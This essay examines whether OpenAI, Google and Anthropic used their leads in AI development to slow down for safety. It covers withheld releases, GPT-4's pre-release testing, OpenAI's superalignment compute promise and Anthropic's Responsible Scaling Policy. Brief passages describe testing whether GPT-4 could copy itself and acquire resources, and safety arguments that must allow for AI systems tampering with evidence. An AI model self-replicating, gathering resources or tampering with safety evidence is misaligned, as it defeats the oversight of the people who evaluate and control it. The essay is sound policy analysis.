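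Hao also reports that Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, told colleagues to scale up the language models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately. OpenAI carried out the first half of this lead-then-slow strategy by training GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, on a new Microsoft supercomputer with 10,000 chips. But in June 2020 it began offering outsiders access to the model, which became a commercial product. Amodei and others who soon left to found Anthropic complained that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the decision before they had a real say. They had fallen out with Altman, so their account is one-sided. Still, it suggests a practical weakness in the strategy, which is that the researchers who create a lead may not control how their company uses it.

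### LaMDA

Google's chatbot began as Meena, a side project of an engineer, Daniel De Freitas. Google described it in a 2020 paper, and the team asked to release it in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said they refused because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

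The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, showed an audience two recorded conversations in which it answered questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. But the public still couldn't use it. De Freitas and a colleague, Noam Shazeer, left late that year to start their own chatbot company, Character, although Pichai had asked them to stay. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, says Google considered a release again in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Google later fired Lemoine and rejected the claim.

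Google had at least two motives for holding back: safety and its business interests. The timing of the refusal Nemade describes suggests that safety mattered, because it came long before ChatGPT, when Google did not yet need an excuse for being behind. Staff also remembered Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that users goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016. But according to Fox Business' sources, executives also feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in annual revenue.

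The two motives are hard to separate because the same fault, inventing facts, threatened both users and the company. When staff asked in December 2022 whether Google had missed an opportunity, Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, said the company had more "reputational risk" and had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", as Entrepreneur reported. He also told them that such models "can make stuff up" and were not ready for a broad release, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2022). He said factual accuracy was really important for search, while bias, toxicity and safety were paramount in other uses. If the model was not ready, Google was partly waiting for a product that worked, and that part of the delay would not count as slowing work it could have continued.

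Google's position changed quickly after ChatGPT. Executives declared a "Code Red" in December, and CNBC found teams testing new question-and-answer designs for search soon after the staff meeting. By 1 February, Fortune (2023) had reported on a memo that asked an AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". On 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, and said it hoped to release it widely within weeks. The company said it often reassesses the conditions for a release and, with so much excitement, wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

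Bard still had the fault that Dean had described, and Google's first previews contained factual errors. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that Google lowered its standards for the launch, which made some people there uneasy. This reversal doesn't show whether safety or reputation had mattered more to Google, because ChatGPT weakened both reasons for holding back. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, withholding a similar chatbot did much less to protect the public. It also did less to protect Google's reputation, because users had begun to expect chatbots to make mistakes.

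Google's caution depended on no competitor releasing a similar product. A follower can end that kind of hold at any time by releasing one, so the leader can't count on having the time. After ChatGPT, Google also tightened its rules on publishing research, which protected its methods from competitors that had built on its papers for years. This suggests that Google cared more about guarding a lead after losing one.

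Not releasing LaMDA hurt Google badly, but the company doesn't seem to have accepted that harm deliberately. It lost two of its leading researchers and let OpenAI introduce the public to chatbots. Hao gives another reason Google fell behind, which has little to do with safety. After GPT-3, Dean proposed that Google's separate research teams pool their computing power to train one giant model, but the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. LaMDA may have been ahead of other chatbots, but Google was slower than OpenAI to bet on ever larger language models. Meanwhile, Google kept working on LaMDA and experimented with using it in Google Assistant. The company says the model became safer and more accurate over the years.

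### The first Claude

Anthropic's earliest detailed explanation for holding back Claude is a short passage in its *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it had since begun offering Claude to customers because the gap between the model and the best public ones had narrowed.

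Amodei later gave a fuller account on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had been afraid that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once ChatGPT started the race anyway, Anthropic felt free to release Claude. He thought the delay had probably given the world a few more months and that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI".

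Six to nine months passed between spring 2022 and ChatGPT's release at the end of November, and Claude came out about a year after its training. Some of that time would have gone into testing and preparing a product anyway, so Amodei's "few months" is a reasonable estimate of how much earlier Anthropic could have started the rush to build chatbots. It is less clear that Anthropic could have won the consumer market, because the company was only about a year old and would have had to find the staff and computing power to serve millions of people.

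Google's conduct supports Amodei's fear. Google had far more money and a similar chatbot, which it had held back for years, yet it changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's success. Hao also finds that other companies and investors did not invest heavily in very large models until ChatGPT came out. An earlier release of Claude could well have had the same effect if it had been as popular. Holding Claude back might therefore have delayed the race for every company, which would be worth more than a few months of safety research at one company.

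Whether Anthropic held a lead during those months depends on whether other companies' unreleased models count. Claude seems to have been better than anything the public could use, and Anthropic still considered it somewhat ahead in March 2023. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If Claude led in the spring, it had probably lost that lead three to five months later and was the second-best model for much of the hold, though nobody outside OpenAI could tell. Amodei remembers that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". Anthropic could reasonably believe it was ahead on the evidence it had at the time, so it passes the first test.

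Nothing suggests that Anthropic slowed its research. It says, plausibly, that it used Claude for safety work, but it has not said that it postponed training a better model. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a document for investors in which Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. This plan fits better with a company that had kept working at full speed and withheld only its product, though a company could also make such a plan after a real pause.

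### A rumour about ChatGPT

According to one rumour, holding Claude back failed because word of it reached OpenAI and hastened ChatGPT. A participant in an online discussion of *Core Views on AI Safety* suggested that somebody at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, and that this was a large part of why the company developed ChatGPT. The participant called this a best guess and put its probability at only about 30 percent.

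Claude existed for at least six months before ChatGPT, early enough for news of it to have reached OpenAI before the launch. Many of Anthropic's early staff had come from OpenAI and may have talked to former colleagues. Hearing that Claude was impressive could have been enough to encourage OpenAI to launch a chatbot.

But OpenAI didn't need Claude to get the idea of building a chatbot. It already had GPT-3, and its researchers had helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, which made chatbots more useful. Google had shown LaMDA on stage in 2021, and Character's chatbots were available in 2022. The participant also named no witness. Word of Claude may have affected when OpenAI launched its chatbot, even if it wasn't the reason OpenAI built one.

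If the rumour is true, Anthropic's secrecy slowed the race less than Amodei believes. But as another participant replied, OpenAI would still have been responsible for deciding to release.

### The dispute over Claude 3

The March 2023 explanation seemed to contain a rule that Anthropic would release a model only when it was not far ahead of what the public already had. A participant in the same online discussion recalled an Anthropic employee saying something similar, that the company wanted to be near the front so that its safety research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. *Core Views on AI Safety* also said that Anthropic did not wish to advance the rate of capabilities progress and therefore generally did not publish capabilities research.

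In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version, Opus, ended GPT-4's long run in first place on Epoch AI's index. People who follow AI safety then argued over whether the company had broken a promise. When one of them asked Anthropic, it said it had no policy against releasing models significantly better than existing ones, and that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably better.

Others disagreed about what Anthropic's staff had said in private. One person said an employee had told them that the idea of a promise was widespread in 2022. Another, who had known the field since before Anthropic existed, replied that staff had talked about being careful with releases but had always made clear these were thoughts about strategy, not commitments. Both relied partly on private conversations that nobody else could check.

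The second account fits the written record better. *Core Views on AI Safety* describes what Anthropic had done and what it hoped to avoid, but makes no promise about future releases. The plan for investors said Anthropic aimed to build a model far better than any then available. The company's formal policy from September 2023 ties releases to how much harm a model could do, regardless of what rivals have released. This can be stricter than a rule based on rivals' releases, because Anthropic can't justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to another company's. But it also lets Anthropic release a model far ahead of its rivals' if the model seems safe.

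People had reason to think Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, because its decision to hold back Claude in 2022 had looked like that policy in action. It is less clear how badly Claude 3 would have broken such a promise. Claude 3 Opus was barely ahead of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but Anthropic considered the advance noticeable. A lab that promises not to push the frontier would need to say how to measure it and how large an advance is too large. If Anthropic's restraint was only ever a preference, rivals had little reason to rely on it and slow down in return.

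### What people said then and what they said later

GPT-2 is the best documented of the three cases. OpenAI published its reasons on the first day and described the work in May, August and November, and the students at Brown wrote their criticisms while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. Later accounts mostly add details from inside the company, such as the decision to keep scaling up.

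Much of the LaMDA story comes from press reports in early 2023 about decisions Google had made one to three years earlier. By then, Google had reason to present itself as careful rather than slow, and De Freitas and Shazeer had a chatbot company to promote. Dean's remarks to staff are more useful because he made them before Google announced a change of course, although he was also answering employees who thought the company had blundered.

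The evidence about the first Claude is the weakest of the three, even though holding it back may have been the biggest sacrifice. Anthropic's public explanation from March 2023 is brief, came when the company was already starting to offer the model, and doesn't mention the consumer market. The evidence that Anthropic feared an arms race, and of how much it gave up, comes mainly from what Amodei said years later, when a reputation for restraint was valuable to his company. He said the decision was "well documented", but the March 2023 passage is much better evidence of the hold than of the motive. Anthropic could strengthen the record by publishing internal messages from 2022 that show what its leaders feared and when they could have launched.

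The GPT-2 and Claude cases are also less independent than they look. Amodei, his sister Daniela and Clark all co-wrote OpenAI's first announcement of GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic. Two of the three decisions to hold back a model therefore came partly from the same few people, who may have been unusually willing to delay a release.

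## OpenAI's lead with GPT-4, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. No rival matched it until Claude 3 Opus came out about a year later. This was the longest clear lead of the period, so OpenAI had a good opportunity to slow down for safety. It spent months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release, partly for safety, but there is little sign that it deliberately gave up any of its lead.

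OpenAI's lead was longer than a year if measured from the end of GPT-4's training. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus about 18 months after that, but must have finished the model some time before releasing it. If it finished Opus three months before release, OpenAI's lead was about 15 months.

### What OpenAI did before release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the main record of those months, describes the model's risks and the company's precautions. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for ways the model could do harm. More than 50 took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this.

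OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain GPT-4. People ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained it to produce the kind they preferred. To train refusals, OpenAI also gave a copy of GPT-4 written rules for sorting each answer into categories, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or a harmful reply. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones.

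On a standard set of prompts, the finished GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for the older GPT-3.5. It was also 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. But GPT-3.5 was a different, weaker model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the extra months. A comparison with an earlier version of GPT-4 would be more useful, and OpenAI gives one for factual accuracy. GPT-4's score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 30 to about 60 percent, but paying customers want accuracy too, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to improve it.

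The Alignment Research Center never had the final version of GPT-4 to test, and it could not train the model further to see whether it would get better at copying itself. The centre called its own testing "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*. OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards were still brittle in some cases.

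### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 could speed up the whole field and lead companies to lower their safety standards, which it called "acceleration risk". It hired forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, to estimate how this risk would change depending on when it released the model, how much it publicized the release and how it sold the model.

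The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months to release GPT-4 would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so readers can't tell whether a delay would have postponed the race by months or only made rivals slightly less hurried, which would have made it much less attractive.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without waiting the extra six months. It demonstrated the model in a live broadcast and offered it to paying ChatGPT subscribers the same day. The company said its recent experience suggested that a quiet launch may not help much when a product gives people new abilities that are easy to use. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had introduced as a modest research preview, is one such product. But this is not a reason against waiting, and the company did not explain why it rejected a longer delay.

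The release of ChatGPT also weakens OpenAI's claim that it took its time with GPT-4 partly to avoid a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about three months after GPT-4's training ended, and within weeks Google began rushing out its own chatbot. OpenAI's board had little warning of the release. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She was not a neutral witness, since she was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, the father of four of her children.

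Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then shortened the time that GPT-4 itself was held back from the public. It launched a new version of its Bing search engine in February 2023 and confirmed in March that Bing's chatbot had been running on GPT-4. Some of the public had therefore used an early version of the model about five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

### A safety delay or ordinary product work

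OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement before launching GPT-4, partly because it feared a race. The figure is approximate, and an earlier version of the same sentence gave eight months. Only seven months passed between the end of training and the release, but some safety work began before training ended.

One explanation for the delay of about eight months in releasing GPT-4 is that OpenAI could have sold the model but chose to keep working on its safety. A forum comment, *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, suggests a less flattering explanation. OpenAI may have needed the time to make the model useful, and the safety testing done alongside that work may have added little delay. The commenter guesses that this kind of adjustment always takes about 20 percent of development time, but offers no data.

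Much of the work on GPT-4 before its launch served both safety and the product. The training that taught GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests also taught it to follow instructions, and people preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70 percent of prompts. An early version refused harmless requests and hedged too much, which would have annoyed customers. To reduce invented facts, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as false. It could collect those only after releasing ChatGPT, so it spent at least some of the time before GPT-4's launch using ChatGPT data to improve GPT-4 as a product.

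The forum comment's explanation is incomplete. A company that only wanted a better chatbot would have had little reason to ask nuclear experts to test it, or to pay forecasters to predict how its launch would affect rivals. A version was also close enough to finished for Microsoft to release it in Bing in February. But that version sometimes insulted and threatened users, so the remaining weeks may have been needed for commercial reasons alone.

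OpenAI later took almost four months to release o3 after announcing it. If four months is an ordinary interval, safety work took up at most about three of GPT-4's seven months. It may have added no time at all if OpenAI had less practice in 2022 and needed longer. Either way, the company was holding back a release, and nothing in its account suggests that it stopped looking for ways to build better models.

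### Growth after the release

OpenAI spent the following year commercialising GPT-4. Nine days after the launch, it announced plugins, which let ChatGPT search the web, run code and use other companies' services. ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for large organisations, followed in August 2023. In November the company introduced GPT-4 Turbo, which was cheaper and could handle much longer documents.

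OpenAI released plugins soon after its own testing had shown a risk in connecting GPT-4 to other tools. One of its outside experts had given the model tools for searching the chemical literature, designing compounds and checking whether suppliers sold them. The expert used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and the same method could have worked for dangerous compounds. OpenAI concluded that developers should test powerful models together with the tools and organisations around them. Although it gave plugins to a small group first, it was moving quickly into an area it had just described as risky.

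The company also protected its lead by withholding details of how it had built GPT-4. It cited "the competitive landscape" as well as safety, in a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*. Such secrecy protects a lead whether the company plans to use it for safety or for growth.

Safety reviews may have had less authority inside OpenAI than its public documents implied. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer at the time, later testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the testimony but does not name the model. Murati ran a competing company by then, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes it less likely that her account was motivated by a grudge.

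### The wait before GPT-5

On 13 April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", as Gizmodo reported. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. If his statement was accurate, OpenAI had gone eight months since it finished training GPT-4 without starting to train its successor, which could look like a training pause.

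Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a pause. He called it "sort of silly" that an early version of the open letter calling for a pause had claimed the training was already under way. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reports that he gave a technical reason at the same event: the era of "giant, giant models" was ending, and OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he also objected that the letter left out the safety issues raised by what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. He was therefore expressing concern about safety while confirming that OpenAI was still building on GPT-4.

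Eight months was not a long gap by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI released GPT-3 more than two years before it finished training GPT-4. A company also needs time to get more chips and prepare more data before a larger training run.

OpenAI's later delays seem to have come from technical difficulty. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. By the end of that year, press reports described a new model as behind schedule and over budget, which started a debate about whether larger models were still bringing the expected gains, according to Fortune (2025). GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025, and rivals caught up with GPT-4 while OpenAI had no clear successor to it. OpenAI never said it was waiting for safety reasons, and the technical and commercial explanations are enough to account for the delay, although from outside it might look like a leader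 spending its lead on safety.

### The promise of a fifth of its computing power

OpenAI made its most explicit promise to use its lead for safety in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). The company said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to control it. It set up a team that aimed to solve the problem in four years, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. It also promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

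Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or very little until the fourth year.

The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so safety's share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. The table shows the share that safety would receive in the author's own example, in which the total triples every year.

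| How OpenAI spreads the promised computing power | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 7% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Even the most generous version becomes a small part of the company's work by the third year. If superintelligence was likely to arrive late in the decade, that share would have been falling as the work became more urgent.

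The team seems to have received very little computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage prevented more ambitious projects.

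Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker in April 2026, puts the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That could have met the narrowest reading of the promise for the first year. It is still hard to believe OpenAI meant this when it announced the 20 percent figure to show how serious it was. The company could also say it had promised the computing power to the problem and expected other teams to contribute, but it did not respond when Kahn asked for comment.

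Kahn's sources were anonymous, and researchers in any AI company are likely to want more chips than they get. But the sources agreed that the team was short of computing power, and differed on the timing. Five said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. If that is right, the dispute over Altman cannot fully explain the shortage.

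Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team of about 25 people, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* reported that he also thought the team had too little say over the company's work. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of AGI had left by August.

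Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with more capable models. The team's work was to continue within OpenAI's wider research (Goldman, 2024). Altman and Brockman wanted to put more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about future ones. This is reasonable, since the best evidence often comes from real models, but it does not explain why the team had so much trouble getting computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it.

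### The five tests

| Test | Before release, August 2022 to March 2023 | After release, March 2023 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Was OpenAI ahead? | Yes, though it could not see rivals' unreleased models | Yes |
| Did it slow something it could have continued? | Perhaps the release, by up to three months | Probably not. The wait for GPT-5 has other explanations |
| Did it give safety as the reason then? | Yes, at the launch | Not for the wait before GPT-5 |
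| Did the time go into safety work? | Partly, along with product work | Some, but far less computing power than it had promised |
| Did it give up time to followers? | No sign of it | Rivals caught up, but there is no sign that OpenAI slowed down to let them |

OpenAI could have followed its forecasters' advice to delay GPT-4's release at a fairly modest cost. A release in September 2023 would have lost it six months of sales, but GPT-4 would still have appeared about six months before Claude 3 Opus if Anthropic had kept to the same schedule. Rivals would also have had less opportunity to copy the model. However, OpenAI did not know in March 2023 how long its lead would last, and Google and Anthropic were both bringing out chatbots. It might also have had trouble persuading Microsoft to wait. OpenAI was unwilling to delay the release, even though it could have continued all its research and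 development in the meantime.

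## Written promises to slow down when ahead

OpenAI's best-known promise about racing applies only when another developer is ahead, so it did not require OpenAI to slow down while it led with GPT-4. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

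This is a promise to drop out of the race, so keeping it would not count as spending a lead. It could still help a careful leader a great deal. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that would rather help the leader than beat it has an enmity of zero, so the leader can be completely safe no matter how small its lead is.

OpenAI would have trouble knowing when the promise applies. It would have to judge for itself that a rival was both likely to win and careful enough to deserve help. The leading company has also changed so often since GPT-4 that a company two years away from AGI would have little idea who was going to build it first.

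### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic made a promise about its own models in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates it as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This duty applied whether or not Anthropic was ahead of its competitors.

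| Version | Date | Effect on the promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The promise stays, but the rules for tests and safeguards become less specific |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The promise stays, but one security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | The duty to delay now depends on what rivals are doing |
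| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may pause in other cases too |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A steady pace of progress does not count as "dramatic acceleration", however much AI contributes to it |

Anthropic began loosening the rules around the promise well before it changed the promise. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. When it loosened its rule on insiders in 2025, it argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. Each change was defensible, but together they showed that Anthropic could easily rewrite its own rules.

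The promise was also becoming more likely to matter. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Most of what remains of the duty to delay is in an appendix on competitors.

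Anthropic also began publishing safety goals with target dates. It grades its own progress on them and does not regard them as hard commitments. By October, it had finished an automated system for testing its safeguards ahead of schedule, moved the deadline for a security project from May to September to free resources for other security work, and retired an alignment goal while it reconsidered which goals were useful. A company can delay or drop such goals without breaking a promise, so they are weaker evidence of what it would do under pressure than the 2023 pledge is.

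### "Anthropic in the lead"

The appendix's first clause, headed "Anthropic in the lead", is the closest any of these companies has come to putting in writing a strategy of gaining a lead and then slowing down. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which seems to be the latest version, the clause applies when Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment until it has one. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

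A strong argument would be hard to produce. It would have to show that even attackers backed by leading states could not do much more harm by using or stealing the model, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse it. It would also have to show that the model had not acquired dangerous goals, while allowing that AI systems might have tampered with the evidence. If Anthropic delayed its work until it could show all this, and the delay used up part of its lead, the case would pass all five tests.

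A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. It can do so in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times as much.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

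Doubling here means doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, together multiplying effective compute by 9. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, multiplying effective compute by 81 (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve less, since progress also depends on things like chips for experiments.

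Version 3.4 does not count AI's contribution as a dramatic acceleration if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose a chip shortage would cut progress to 40 percent of its usual pace, but help from AI makes research 2.5 times as fast. Progress then continues at its usual pace, even though AI is responsible for 60 percent of it. Anthropic excludes this case because a steady overall pace may well stay steady. That is sensible for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway progress, but a company in this position could depend heavily on AI systems it does not fully understand and have no duty to delay under this part of the definition.

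### A lead of three months

Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant", the two words the clause depends on. Suppose Anthropic will finish a highly capable model on 1 January, its closest rival will have one on 1 April, and a strong safety argument would take five months to prepare.

If "soon" means within six months, the clause never applies and Anthropic doesn't have to delay. If it means within two months, the clause applies in January and Anthropic has to stop improving its models. Its lead then shrinks by a month every month. The duty to delay ends after two months if a significant lead is at least one month, or after one month if it is at least two. Either way, Anthropic could resume long before the safety argument was ready. Under the 2023 promise, it would have waited all five months if the missing safeguards had taken that long, and the rival would have overtaken it in April.

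If Anthropic leads by L months and the smallest lead that counts as significant is T months, the clause can require at most L − T months of delay against a rival that keeps working at full speed. Since GPT-4, the typical lead has been about three months. Plan C's pause would also leave part of the lead unspent, but it would do so to allow more careful work later, whereas Anthropic may keep a significant lead simply to stay ahead.

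The requirement for clear evidence makes the clause even less likely to apply. Companies can hide up to four months of progress in unreleased models, so Anthropic will rarely be sure that nobody is close, and when it is unsure, it has no duty to delay. The clause would be much stronger if Anthropic had to delay unless it had clear evidence that a rival was about to catch up. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

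The appendix has a second clause that applies when a leader has careful rivals close behind. Together, the two clauses have the following results once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model.

| Anthropic's evidence about its rivals | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or its lead is no longer significant |
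| Strong evidence that every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until it is at least as careful as they are |
| At least one such rival cannot make that argument | No duty to delay |
| Not enough evidence to tell | No duty to delay |

The second clause resembles responding in kind, a strategy that can sustain restraint in some race models. But it applies only if every nearby rival is careful, so one reckless company can release Anthropic from it. In a third clause, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any much better safety measure that a competitor has adopted at reasonable cost, though not necessarily to delay its models while it does so.

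### Recognising the threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a filing on 10 November 2026, before its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its current models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has seen. The clause also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so its first condition was probably met or close to being met.

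Anthropic may have been late to recognise this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the line for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. METR estimates that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, so the true pace could be well below or well above that line.

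If the models did cross it in July, almost four months passed before Anthropic said so, which is longer than the typical lead. A leader could lose its whole lead while still deciding whether the clause applied. Anthropic has warned investors that it had not always noticed faster progress immediately and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

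Even so, the clause probably did not require Anthropic to slow down that month. OpenAI and Google were so close in the public rankings that it would have been hard to find clear evidence that neither would soon have a similar model. Anthropic's measures in November included postponing a training run, and Amodei called them voluntary.

In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic explained that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and that this had always been true. In version 3.4, the company says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the clauses do not apply. This is useful because it prevents anyone inside the company from arguing that the policy forbids a pause. But any company is free to pause, and saying so gives rivals little reason to expect that it will.

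Amodei went further in a parenthesis in his November essay, writing that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but it applies only if Anthropic concludes that AI cannot be built safely, which is much less likely than concluding that making it safe needs more time.

### The argument against pausing alone

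Anthropic justified the 2026 change on the grounds that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others trained and released models without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Amodei adds that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

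How convincing this is depends on whether the danger comes only from the company that finishes first. Suppose the leader's model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the follower's has a 20 percent chance. A long pause would cut the leader's figure to 5 percent. But if only the winner's model matters, a pause that lets the follower win raises the risk from 10 to 20 percent. The leader should then pause for no longer than its lead, which is roughly what the clause requires.

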